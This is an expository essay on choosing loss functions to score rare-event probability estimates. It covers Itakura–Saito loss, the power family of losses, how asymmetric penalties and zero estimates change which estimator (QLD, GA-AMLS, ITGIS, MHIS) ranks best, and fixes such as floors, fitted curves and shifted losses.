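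In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) call a loss proper if its expected value over the outcomes is lowest at the true probability. They show that each smooth proper loss has a weight function ω, and that the slope of the expected loss is (p̂ − p)ω(p̂). The weight is constant for squared error and 1/p̂² for Itakura–Saito loss, which therefore puts much more weight on small probabilities.

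Near zero, this weight function grows as 1/p̂², which Buja and colleagues identify as the threshold at which the loss on a single outcome no longer has a lower bound. They knew of no proposed loss with this property. In the formula above, the loss when the event does not occur is ln p̂, which falls without limit as p̂ approaches zero.

As a result, the single-trial form is a poor way to score rare-event estimates directly against outcomes. In the earlier case of p = 10⁻⁷ and 65,536 trials, the event never occurs in 99.3% of tests. In those tests, the average loss is −16.1 for the correct estimate and −27.6 for an estimate of 10⁻¹², so the wrong estimate scores better. The correct estimate still has the lower expected loss, because a single occurrence adds about 15 million to the wrong estimate's average loss. Scoring against a reference probability avoids this dependence on whether the event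 happens to occur during the test.

Wu and Hilton cite a different work for the loss's propriety, *Models as Approximations II* (2016) by Buja, Brown and colleagues. Its version of the loss covers a whole probability distribution, so for a yes-or-no event it adds a second Itakura–Saito term that compares 1 − p̂ with 1 − p. For rare events, this term is approximately (p̂ − p)²/2. When p is 10⁻⁵ and p̂ is ten times too high, the term is only about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so omitting it makes no practical difference.

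### Origin in speech processing

The Itakura–Saito loss is named after the Japanese engineers Fumitada Itakura and Shuzo Saito. In *Early developments of LPC speech coding techniques*, Itakura (1990) dates their speech analysis and synthesis system to 1966. The system describes a short stretch of speech with a few parameters, from which a receiver can rebuild the sound. These parameters determine a smooth power spectrum, which gives the expected power at each frequency. Itakura and Saito chose the parameters that made the recorded speech most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

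Suppose the signal at one frequency is a complex Gaussian variable with expected power v, and the recording has power x there. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is x/v + ln v. This has the same form as the single-trial loss, and subtracting its minimum gives

x/v − ln(x/v) − 1,

which is Itakura–Saito loss with x as the truth and v as the estimate. *Estimation with Low-Rank Time-Frequency Synthesis Models* (2018) gives this equivalence for a Gaussian model of audio signals. Adding the losses over all frequencies gives the fit of the whole spectrum, much as an evaluator averages over targets.

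Multiplying x and v by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. djmw (2019), in *Itakura-Saito divergence*, gives this as the reason the loss suits audio spectra, where power varies widely between frequencies. A loss for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ needs the same property. Economists also use the loss in work on forecasting the volatility of asset prices, and Gneiting lists it under the name from that work, QLIKE.

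The outcome of a trial is 0 or 1, not Gaussian, so the likelihood argument does not apply to rare events. Maximum likelihood for such outcomes leads to log-loss, which is −ln p̂ if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p̂) if it does not. For small probabilities, reporting p̂ instead of the true probability p raises the expected log-loss by about p(r − 1 − ln r). The factor in brackets is Itakura–Saito loss with r replaced by 1/r, so a tenfold overestimate adds 6.70p and a tenfold underestimate adds 1.40p. Because of the factor p, the same relative error adds 10,000 times as much loss at p = 10⁻⁵ as at p = 10⁻⁹.

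### Two requirements that leave only one loss

Wu and Hilton give two reasons for choosing Itakura–Saito loss. It is proper, and it depends only on the ratio of p to p̂.

Squared error and log-loss are also proper, so propriety alone would not have settled the choice. Under any proper loss, the true probability is the best report, but which of two wrong reports scores better can depend on the loss. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) cites experiments by Merkle and Steyvers in which some proper losses ranked forecasters similarly and others very differently. All four losses in the first table depend only on the ratio, so that property is not enough to settle the choice either.

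Together, the two requirements determine the loss completely, apart from a constant multiplier. Gneiting presents a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that, under mild smoothness conditions, the losses that elicit the mean are exactly the Bregman losses, which have the form

φ(p) − φ(p̂) − φ′(p̂)(p − p̂)

for some convex function φ. This is the height of φ at p above its tangent line at p̂. The derivative of the loss with respect to p̂ is φ″(p̂)(p̂ − p).

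If the loss is also some function f of r alone, its derivative with respect to p̂ must equal f′(r)/p. Setting the two equal and writing p̂ as rp gives

φ″(rp) × p² × (r − 1) = f′(r).

The right side does not depend on p, so the left side cannot either, which requires φ″(t) = c/t² for some constant c. Then f′(r) = c(r − 1)/r², and integrating from r = 1 gives f(r) = c(1/r + ln r − 1).

An evaluator who accepts both of Wu and Hilton's reasons therefore cannot choose how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. A loss that depends only on r and treats the two symmetrically cannot elicit the mean.

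### Does propriety matter when evaluators know the truth?

One objection is that propriety is irrelevant in these tests. It is usually required so that forecasters have an incentive to report their true beliefs when only outcomes are available. Here the evaluator compares p̂ directly with a reference probability, and every loss in the first table has its minimum, zero, at p̂ = p, so distorting the exact answer cannot improve the score.

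Buja and colleagues distinguish losses that compare an estimate with a true parameter, as in Abraham Wald's decision theory, from losses that compare it with an observation. This distinction supports part of the objection. The absolute error |p̂ − p| is a legitimate loss of the first kind, even though it is not the expected value of any proper loss on outcomes. By that standard, log squared error is legitimate too.

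But the estimator, unlike the evaluator, has no access to p. Its designer must decide what it should report when the evidence fits several values of p, and the loss determines which report scores best. In the two-value example, switching from log squared error to Itakura–Saito loss raises the best report fiftyfold for the same evidence.

The choice of loss also affects anything that evaluators tune to minimize it. Wu and Hilton pass each method's raw outputs through a curve, ap̂ᶜ + b, and fit its three constants separately for Itakura–Saito loss and log squared error. The simplest such fit gives every target the same estimate. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ under Itakura–Saito loss and 10⁻⁷ under log squared error.

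Weighting the targets can make a proper loss improper. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that includes Itakura–Saito loss, and they multiply each target's loss by a power of the target's true probability. They argue that these weights create no incentive to misestimate, because the weighted average is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth. But log squared error, which they classify as improper, also meets this condition, so the condition is not enough to show that a loss is proper.

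When p is uncertain, weights that depend on p change the best report. Gneiting proves that after a loss is multiplied by w(p), the best report is the same summary as before, but of the distribution reweighted by w(p). In the nearly symmetric version of Parulekar and Liu's loss, the weight is 1/√p. The best report in the two-value example is then 10⁻⁷, as under log squared error, rather than the mean.

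A proper loss also does not necessarily favor an unbiased estimator. Suppose an estimator returns 0.1p in half of its runs and 1.9p in the other half. It is unbiased, and its average Itakura–Saito loss is 3.43. Multiplying every estimate by 5.26, the average of 1/r, minimizes the loss at 0.83 but raises the average estimate to 5.26p. This can happen because propriety concerns an average over the values p might have, given the available information, while unbiasedness concerns an average over the estimates a method might return for one fixed p.

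In Wu and Hilton's results, the choice between the two losses made little difference. The average ranking of ITGIS, MHIS and QLD was the same under both losses at each model size. The best method changed in only two of the 24 pairs of model and input distribution, from QLD to ITGIS for spanish on the 1-layer model and from MHIS to ITGIS for caps on the 2-layer model. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Wu and Hilton tuned the sampling temperatures of ITGIS and MHIS for Itakura–Saito loss and reused them for log squared error.

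Parulekar and Liu found a larger effect when they scored estimates without fitting a curve first. GA-AMLS had a lower log squared error than QLD at all three model sizes, but QLD did better under Itakura–Saito loss. The fitting step probably explains much of the contrast between the two papers. A fitted curve can shift all of a method's estimates up or down to suit the loss. Raw estimates keep the method's bias, and QLD's upward bias helps it under Itakura–Saito loss.

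## Deciding how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate

A metric should favor an upward bias only if underestimates do more harm than overestimates. An underestimate can lead people to miss a hazard, an overestimate can lead them to act on a false alarm, and the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Every loss function weights one against the other, even if its users never chose the weighting. Itakura–Saito loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate as much as a 2,200-fold overestimate. Relative error penalizes even an estimate of zero no more than a twofold overestimate.

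Suppose an inspection costs $1,000 and would prevent a failure that costs $10 billion. The inspection is worthwhile if the probability of failure, p, is above 10⁻⁷, the ratio of the two costs. If p = 10⁻⁶ but the estimate, p̂, is 10⁻⁸, the owner saves $1,000 by skipping the inspection but accepts an expected loss of $10,000, so the error costs $9,000. If p = 10⁻⁸ but p̂ = 10⁻⁶, the owner spends $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100, so the error costs $900. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of 100, but the underestimate costs ten times as much. An error costs nothing if p and p̂ are on the same side of 10⁻⁷.

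### Adding up the cost over many thresholds

Let t be the probability above which a precaution is worthwhile. If t lies between the true probability p and the estimate p̂, the user makes the wrong choice and loses |t − p| times the size of the harm. Different users have different thresholds, so an evaluator can take a weighted sum of these losses over all values of t. Buja and colleagues show that every proper loss is a weighted sum of this kind.

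Parulekar and Liu use the weight t^(−α), where α is a number the evaluator chooses. The loss is then

L = ∫ (t − p) t^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

For an underestimate, the integral runs from a higher limit to a lower one and t − p is negative, so the loss is still positive. A larger α puts more weight on low thresholds, which apply to users for whom the harm is very large compared with the cost of the precaution.

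When α = 0, the integrand is t − p and the loss is (p̂ − p)²/2, half the squared error. When α = 2, the integrand is 1/t − p/t² and the loss is ln(p̂/p) + p/p̂ − 1, the Itakura–Saito loss.

Substituting t = pu separates the rarity of the target from the size of the error:

L = p^(2−α) × f(r), where f(r) = ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, with u running from 1 to r.

Parulekar and Liu multiply each target's loss by p^(α−2), which cancels the first factor and leaves f(r). For any α other than 1 or 2,

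f(r) = (r^(2−α) − 1)/(2 − α) − (r^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

The table gives f(r) for five values of α. The last three columns show the ratio of the penalty for an underestimate to the penalty for an overestimate by the same factor.

| α | f(r) | Penalty ratio, factor of 2 | Penalty ratio, factor of 10 | Penalty ratio, factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (r − 1)²/2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | r − 1 − ln r | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
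| 1.5 | 2(√r + 1/√r − 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/r + ln r − 1 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 26 |
| 3 | (1 − 1/r)²/2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

At α = 1.5, replacing r with 1/r leaves the loss unchanged, so overestimating and underestimating by the same factor have the same loss. The row for α = 1 shows the form that log-loss takes for small probabilities.

The thresholds also give some of these values of α a practical meaning. Suppose all users pay the same for their precaution, and their thresholds are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The loss from a wrong choice, as a multiple of the precaution's cost, is |t − p|/t. The even spread contributes another factor of 1/t, so the combined weight is 1/t², which corresponds to α = 2. A false alarm then wastes at most the cost of one precaution, while a missed hazard can cause a loss many times larger. If all users instead face the same harm and their precautions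 differ in price, the same spread of thresholds gives α = 1, and overestimates cause larger losses than underestimates.

The cost ratio in a single decision is therefore not the penalty ratio. In the inspection example, the harm costs ten million times as much as the precaution, and that ratio determines the threshold, not α.

### Choosing α

For an error by a factor of m, the penalty ratio is R(m) = f(1/m)/f(m). Substituting u = 1/v in the numerator gives

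f(1/m) = ∫ (v − 1) v^(−α) × v^(2α−3) dv, with v running from 1 to m.

Without the factor v^(2α−3), this would be f(m). The ratio is therefore a weighted average of v^(2α−3) between 1 and m. At α = 1.5 the exponent is zero and the ratio is 1 for errors of every size. Above 1.5, the ratio is greater than 1 and grows with m. At α = 2 it is

R(m) = (m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m + 1/m − 1),

which for m = 10 is 6.70/1.40, or about 4.8.

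Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing α by first picking the smallest error factor that matters and the lowest acceptable ratio of the underestimate's penalty to the overestimate's at that factor. No simple formula gives the matching α, but the ratio always rises with α, so bisection finds it. Suppose a tenfold underestimate should be penalized at least ten times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. The ratio is 1 at α = 1.5 and 100 at α = 3, so the answer lies between them. The midpoint, 2.25, gives 10.4, slightly too high, and the next midpoint, 1.875, gives 3.2, too low. Further halving leads to about 2.24. Because the ratio grows with the size of the error, this α also meets the requirement for larger errors, with a ratio of about 118 for a factor of 100. For a factor of 2, the ratio is only about 2.

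No fixed α can keep the ratio above a set value greater than 1 for arbitrarily small errors. As m approaches 1, the average covers only values of v close to 1, so R(m) approaches 1. Penalizing an error by a factor of 1.1 ten times as heavily in one direction as in the other would take an α of nearly 20, and the ratio for a tenfold error would then be about 10²⁰.

Parulekar and Liu also suggest ranges of α for different uses. The penalty ratios here follow from the formula above.

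| Use | Suggested α | Penalty ratio, factor of 2 | Penalty ratio, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison of methods | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Product safety oversight | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| Stress tests of the rarest events | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 22 |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 3 to 6 | 4 to 60 | 100 to 350,000 |

For the last two uses, they also give rarer targets extra weight.

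The range for catastrophic-risk audits has a serious drawback. When α is above 2, the penalty for an overestimate can never exceed 1/((α − 1)(α − 2)), but an underestimate reaches that penalty when it is too low by a factor of only (α − 1)/(α − 2). At α = 3, an estimator that reports a probability of 1 for every target scores slightly better than one that always reports half the true probability. At α = 6, it also scores better than one that is always 20% too low. Parulekar and Liu intend this setting for auditors who will tolerate many false alarms, but even they would learn nothing from an estimator that always reports 1.

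Changing α can also change which estimate an uncertain estimator should report. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) points out that many asymmetric losses still make the mean the best report, and the power family does so for every α when the targets are unweighted. With the weights p^(α−2), the best report becomes the mean of p^(α−1) divided by the mean of p^(α−2). In the earlier example, with 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ equally likely, the best report rises from 10⁻⁷ at α = 1.5 to almost 10⁻⁵ at α = 3. A high α in the weighted loss therefore encourages estimators to report close to the highest plausible probability.

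### The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS reverses

Parulekar and Liu scored the same raw estimates at α = 1.5 and α = 2, with a small adjustment that keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. Only losses at the same α are comparable.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
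| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

The reversal holds across most distributions. GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 pairs of model and distribution at α = 1.5, and QLD has the lower loss in all 24 at α = 2. The near tie on the 2-layer model comes from the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 and QLD 66. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD 52. But GA-AMLS's advantage at α = 1.5 is less consistent when Parulekar and Liu drop the targets with the noisiest reference probabilities.

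At α = 2, QLD's upward bias adds little to its loss. QLD's average loss on the 1-layer model is 7.9, which an estimator would also get by overestimating every target about 7,000-fold or by underestimating every target by a factor of 11.

A few severe underestimates can also dominate an average at α = 2. On english with the 1-layer model, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 1,184 over 256 targets. One target underestimated by a factor of about 300,000 could produce nearly all of that loss. At α = 1.5, the same error would add only about 4 to the average.

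Economists have found similar reversals. Patton proves that two forecasters rank the same way under every loss that elicits the mean if one forecaster has all the other's information, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. In Patton's study of US inflation forecasts, the Survey of Professional Forecasters did better than the Michigan Survey of Consumers under squared error. It did worse under losses that penalized errors in one direction more heavily, although these losses also elicit the mean.

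QLD and GA-AMLS don't meet the condition that the models be correct, because both only approximate the real distribution of activations. Eliciting a geometric mean instead wouldn't remove the problem. Navas (2026) notes in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* that two losses suited to the normalized geometric mean of probability distributions can also rank the same forecasters in opposite orders.

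Patton therefore recommends telling forecasters the exact loss in advance, because naming the mean as the target is not enough. For rare-event estimators, this means fixing α before seeing the results. Otherwise an evaluator could choose α to suit a favored method.

An evaluator can also check whether the choice of α matters. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes the Murphy diagram, a plot of average cost at each decision threshold. If one set of forecasts has a curve that is never higher than another's, it is at least as good under every loss in the class. When the loss depends only on r, the thresholds can be multiples of p. The evaluator then compares the share of targets that each estimator overestimates by more than a given factor, and the share it underestimates by more than that factor. An estimator with the smaller share in both directions, at every factor, is better at every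 α. The reversal implies that neither QLD nor GA-AMLS has this advantage over the other. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) provides statistical tests that compare forecasts across a range of values of a parameter such as α.

### Safety margins and information

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the better estimator depends on its use. QLD may suit a conservative audit of catastrophic risks, and GA-AMLS may suit an application where false alarms are harmful. This is reasonable, because an auditor should accept many overestimates to avoid one underestimate if an overestimate leads only to a closer look at a harmless output while an underestimate lets a disaster through.

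But anyone can add an upward bias to any estimator by multiplying its outputs by a constant. Suppose an estimator is ten times too high on half its targets and ten times too low on the other half. A second estimator multiplies these outputs by 5.

| Estimator | Values of r | Average loss, α = 1.5 | Average loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 and 10 | 2.96 | 4.05 |
| Original × 5 | 0.5 and 50 | 5.33 | 1.62 |

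These two estimators contain the same information, yet their ranking reverses just as it does for QLD and GA-AMLS. A lower loss at α = 2 can therefore come from a larger safety margin rather than a better ability to tell likely targets from unlikely ones.

A rough calculation suggests that rescaling the estimates could change the published comparison. At α = 2, the best multiplier is the average of 1/r. GA-AMLS has a loss of 670 on the 1-layer model. If its average ln r is near zero, its average 1/r is about 671. Multiplying every estimate by 671 would lower the loss to ln 671, or about 6.5, which is below QLD's 7.9. QLD might also improve with its own multiplier, so a fair comparison would adjust both.

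Wu and Hilton fit a curve to each method's outputs, which is a more flexible adjustment of the same kind. With this adjustment, and even without the later bug fix, QLD's Itakura–Saito losses were 1.70, 2.09 and 2.16 on the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models, compared with 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 for the best constant estimate. QLD's outputs therefore contain information about which targets are more likely, although its raw losses at α = 2 are all worse than the constant's.

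At α = 1.5, a constant estimate of 10⁻⁷ also beats the raw estimates of both methods. Every target in the testbed has a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so the constant is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. Its loss can't exceed 16.2, which is lower than every average in the table of results. The comparison is unfair because picking this constant requires knowing the range from which the evaluators chose their targets. Still, the result shows how much a few very large errors can raise an average loss.

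QLD's upward bias is also an unreliable safety margin. On hex with the 2-layer model, its average loss at α = 2 is about 14,600. For a true probability of at least 10⁻⁹, no overestimate can have a loss above 20, so QLD must have severely underestimated some of these targets. An auditor who treated its estimates as upper bounds would have missed these underestimates.

A deliberate multiplier makes the size of the margin explicit, but someone has to choose it. Parulekar and Liu object to Wu and Hilton's fitting step because it uses the true probabilities of the rare targets, which nobody has in deployment. One alternative is to measure the bias on more common targets. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS this way, on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can measure. QLD's overestimates grow as targets get rarer, so a correction measured on common targets would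 probably be too small for rare ones.

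## Scoring an estimate of exactly zero

A safety multiplier cannot correct an estimate of zero, because zero times any number is zero. Crude Monte Carlo, ITGIS and MHIS often return zero in these tests.

As r approaches 0, ln r falls without limit and 1/r grows without limit, so log squared error and Itakura–Saito loss both become infinite. One zero among 256 targets makes the average loss infinite, however accurate the other 255 estimates are, so an estimator with one zero gets the same score as an estimator with 200. Relative error penalizes zeros too lightly. It gives a zero a loss of 1 and a tenfold overestimate, which is usually a more useful answer, a loss of 9.

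In the power family, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) when α is below 1 and an infinite penalty otherwise. The member with α = 1.5 treats overestimates and underestimates equally, and members with smaller α penalize overestimates more. Every member with a finite penalty at zero is in this second group, so an evaluator who wants equal treatment or a heavier penalty on underestimates needs a separate rule for zeros.

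### Dropping the target

The simplest rule is to leave out the targets with zero estimates and average the error over the rest. This assumes that the zeros are unrelated to the size of the error, which is almost never true. With crude Monte Carlo, 2¹⁶ samples and p = 10⁻⁷, the rare nonzero estimates are about 150 times too high, so an unbiased estimator appears to overestimate every time.

Dropping zero estimates also favors estimators that return zero on hard targets. Suppose one estimator is within a factor of two on the ten easiest of 100 targets and returns zero on the other 90, while another is wrong by a factor of five on all 100. The first has the better average once its zeros are dropped, although it gives a usable estimate for only 10 targets.

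A fairer comparison of two estimators uses only the targets where both returned a positive number, and reports each one's share of zeros next to the result. The reader then has two numbers per estimator and must decide how to weigh them.

### Replacing zero with a floor

Another rule replaces zero with a small positive number, the floor. The evaluator should also raise every other estimate below the floor to the floor, because otherwise an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ would score worse than an estimate of zero.

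The difficulty is that the floor determines the penalty for a zero estimate. The table gives the loss at three true probabilities for two floors that both look negligibly small.

| True probability p | Itakura–Saito loss, floor 10⁻¹⁰ | Itakura–Saito loss, floor 10⁻¹² | Log squared error, floor 10⁻¹⁰ | Log squared error, floor 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 | 992 | 5.3 | 48 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 992 | about 100,000 | 48 | 133 |
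| 10⁻⁵ | about 100,000 | about 10 million | 133 | 260 |

With 256 targets, a single estimate of zero at p = 10⁻⁷ adds about 4 to the average Itakura–Saito loss if the floor is 10⁻¹⁰, and about 390 if it is 10⁻¹². Log squared error is much less sensitive to the floor, but the choice of floor can still reverse a ranking. Suppose all the targets have p = 10⁻⁷. One estimator is exactly right on 90% of them and returns zero on the rest, and another is ten times too low on every target. The first has an average log squared error of 4.8 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ and 13.3 with a floor of 10⁻¹², while the second has 5.3 with either floor.

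With a fixed floor, the loss also no longer depends only on r, so it doesn't treat rare and common targets equally. In each column of the table, a zero receives a much larger penalty at p = 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁹. A user may want this, since missing a more probable event does more harm.

### A general result on logarithms and zeros

Economists have the same problem when they study the effect of a program on earnings, Y, which are zero for some people. They often replace ln Y with a function such as ln(1 + Y), which is close to ln Y for large values but defined at zero. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) prove that this makes the estimated effect depend on the units of Y, such as dollars or cents. If the program changes the share of people with zero earnings, a researcher can obtain an average effect of any size by changing the units. Changing the constant c in ln(c + Y) alters the estimate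 in the same way.

The result comes from people who move from zero to a positive amount. Their percentage change is undefined, so the function assigns it a value that grows with the scale of the numbers. When the scale is already large, multiplying Y by a factor a changes the average effect by roughly ln a times the change in the share of people above zero. Chen and Roth reran ten published analyses after multiplying the outcome by 100, and the estimated effect changed by more than 100% in five of them. One estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453, a change of 0.252. The program in that study had moved 5.5% of people off zero, so the formula predicts a change of 0.055 × ln 100, or about 0.253.

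The same applies to the average of ln(c + p̂), which measures whether one estimator's outputs are generally higher than another's. Here, replacing one estimator with the other corresponds to the program. If one returns zero on 30% of targets and the other on 10%, each tenfold reduction in a small c widens the difference between their averages by about 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46.

For losses, the problem is worse than the theorem implies, because the penalty for a zero grows faster than a logarithm. It grows as the square of ln(p/c) under log squared error and as p/c under Itakura–Saito loss. As c shrinks, the zeros dominate the average until the accuracy of the other estimates has almost no effect on it.

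Chen and Roth also prove that no measure of the effect can be an average over individuals, independent of units, and computable from separate distributions of outcomes with and without the program. This result carries over less well, because an evaluator has both the estimate and the reference probability for every target, while an economist never observes the same person both with and without the program. An evaluator can therefore use a metric that is an average over targets, depends only on r, and is defined at zero. Relative error is one such metric, although it has the other faults already described.

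Their advice does apply to rare-event estimates. They suggest either reporting the two kinds of change separately or stating how much a move away from zero should count. The second option could mean treating a zero as a thousandfold underestimate on every target. The choice of 1,000 is still arbitrary, but readers can see it and disagree with it, and the penalty is the same however rare the event is.

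### Reporting an upper confidence bound

The chance that an event with probability p never occurs in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). This falls to 5% when Np is about 3, which is why the "rule of three" in medical statistics gives 3/N as an approximate 95% upper bound on p after N samples without an occurrence. For N = 2¹⁶, the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The bound is a worst case, so scoring it as an estimate will usually record a large overestimate. The bound is 458 times too high for p = 10⁻⁷ and about 46,000 times too high for p = 10⁻⁹. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5N) as a best estimate instead. In their example, about 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none in 50 patients. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 6%, which makes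 the hospital look worse than the national rate, while 2/(5N) gives 0.8%, which makes it look better. They also warn that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism, as would happen if an auditor added up the bounds on the probabilities of many harmful outputs.

If an evaluator reports an upper bound when a run has no occurrences and an ordinary estimate otherwise, seeing the event once lowers the reported probability from 3/N to 1/N. But Cook calculates in *First time seeing a rare event* that the first occurrence raises the 95% interval from between 0 and 3/N to between about 0.1/N and 4.7/N. An evaluator who wants bounds should therefore use them for every target and score them by how often the true probability exceeds them.

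A lenient loss can make the upper bound 3/N look like a good estimator when it replaces estimates of zero. If the true probabilities are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, crude Monte Carlo with this replacement has an average Itakura–Saito loss of about 5. That is better than QLD's raw loss of 7.9 on the 1-layer model at α = 2, although this method gives nearly every target the same estimate.

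The rule of three also requires independent samples from the original distribution, so it does not apply to zeros from ITGIS and MHIS. If an importance sampler draws N independent inputs and none triggers the target, the target's probability under the sampler's distribution is probably below 3/N. Its probability under the original distribution could be higher by a factor of up to the largest possible importance weight, which is often enormous. Successive inputs in MHIS are also not independent, so they carry less information than N independent draws. A zero from either method means the search failed, and it places almost no limit on p.

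### Fitting a correction

Wu and Hilton fit the curve ap̂ᶜ + b to the outputs. This turns an estimate of zero into b, so they don't have to choose a replacement by hand. The constant a corrects an overall bias, and c stretches or compresses the range of the estimates, since ap̂ᶜ is a straight line with slope c on a logarithmic scale. The constant b keeps the result above zero and hardly changes the larger estimates.

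Wu and Hilton fit a separate curve for each method on each model and input distribution, then score it by leave-one-out cross-validation. With 256 targets, they set one aside, fit the curve's constants on the other 255, and apply the curve to the method's output for the omitted target. They repeat this for every target and average the losses. Because a target's true probability is never used to fit its own correction, memorizing the answers doesn't improve the score.

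The fit changes every estimate of zero to b. Itakura–Saito loss is minimized in expectation by the mean, so the best b is close to the average true probability of the targets on which the method returned zero, as long as the other fitted estimates are much larger than b. The fit therefore applies a floor that is set using the true probabilities.

Fitting b can make zeros informative. Suppose the true probabilities are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and a method is exact above 10⁻⁷ but returns zero for everything below. Its loss before the fit is infinite. The fit sets b to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which brings the average loss on the zeros to about 0.8 and the overall average to about 0.4. The zeros score well because they correctly separate the rarest targets from the rest. If the same number of zeros fell on random targets, no b would work well, because adding a value large enough for the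 more probable targets would make the accurate estimates for rare ones far too high.

The fit also limits how badly a method can score. If the outputs contain no information about p, setting a to zero gives every target the constant b, so the fitted loss is close to that of the best constant. ARC therefore treats the constant baseline as the performance of crude Monte Carlo after fitting. This is nearly right, but crude Monte Carlo would return a positive estimate for about 6% of evenly spread targets, so it should do slightly better than a constant.

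The fitted score measures how much a method's outputs reveal about p after recalibration, not how close the raw outputs are to p.

Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has the true probabilities of rare targets in deployment. Without them, a user who gets a zero from MHIS has no b to replace it with. Cross-validation does not resolve this objection, because it tests the curve on a new target from the same model, input distribution and range of probabilities. Wu and Hilton fit new constants whenever the model or distribution changes.

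The argument for the fit is that it is meant to compare ideas rather than finished tools. A constant bias is easy to remove if someone can measure it, but no later adjustment can supply information that the outputs lack. The fit also cancels any advantage from a built-in safety margin. These are good reasons for a researcher to use the fit when deciding which approach to develop, but they are weaker for a user who has to act on one raw number.

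### Shifting the loss

Parulekar and Liu change the loss instead of the estimates. Their shifted-power loss replaces the weight t^(−α) in the power family with (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is a small positive number. The unshifted weight becomes infinite at t = 0, but the shifted weight never exceeds ε^(−α), so the loss for a zero estimate is finite.

The shift has a simple interpretation. Writing s = t + ε in the integral gives the ordinary power loss with ε added to both the estimate and the true probability. At α = 2 this is

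L = ln R + 1/R − 1, with R = (p̂ + ε)/(p + ε).

A plain floor changes only the estimate. Because the shift changes both numbers, an exact estimate still has R = 1 and a loss of zero, and the unweighted loss remains proper. For a zero estimate, R = ε/(p + ε), and the loss is

p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε).

With p = 10⁻⁷, this penalty is about 993 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and about 100,000 for ε = 10⁻¹². The floor gave almost exactly the same penalties, so although the shift preserves propriety, the evaluator still has to choose ε arbitrarily.

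A small ε gives zeros a very large penalty, and a large ε distorts the losses of positive estimates. Parulekar and Liu prove a limit on the distortion. Let p_min be the smallest true probability in the test, m the largest error factor of interest, and η the tolerated distortion. If

ε ≤ (p_min/m) × ((1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1),

then, after weighting by p^(α−2), the shifted loss is lower than the unshifted one by at most a fraction η for every error up to a factor of m. They also suggest a rule of thumb, ε = 0.01 × p_min/m.

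The main results use ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² at α = 1.5 and ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ at α = 2. By the formula, with p_min = 10⁻⁹ and a tolerance of 5%, the first value covers errors up to a factor of 10 and the second up to a factor of about 79. Many estimates in the test have larger errors.

Outside the guaranteed range, the shift can distort the loss substantially. For p = 10⁻⁹ and α = 1.5, a thousandfold underestimate and a thousandfold overestimate should both have a loss of 59. The shift lowers the underestimate's loss to 26 but leaves the overestimate's at 59. An estimate of zero has a loss of 30. For the rarest targets, the nominally symmetric loss therefore penalizes an estimate of zero about half as much as one that is a thousand times too high.

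The penalty for a zero also depends strongly on the target:

| True probability p | Loss for a zero, α = 1.5 | Loss for a zero, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 334 | 303,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,377 | 30 million |

A single estimate of zero for a target with p = 10⁻⁵ adds more than 100,000 to the average loss over 256 targets at α = 2. The weights make the loss nearly independent of rarity for moderate errors, but not for estimates of zero.

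To test how much the choice of ε matters, Parulekar and Liu recomputed their results with values spanning four orders of magnitude. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the 1- and 4-layer models at every value of ε, and it remained nearly tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. At α = 2, QLD had the lowest loss on all three models for every ε from 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ upward.

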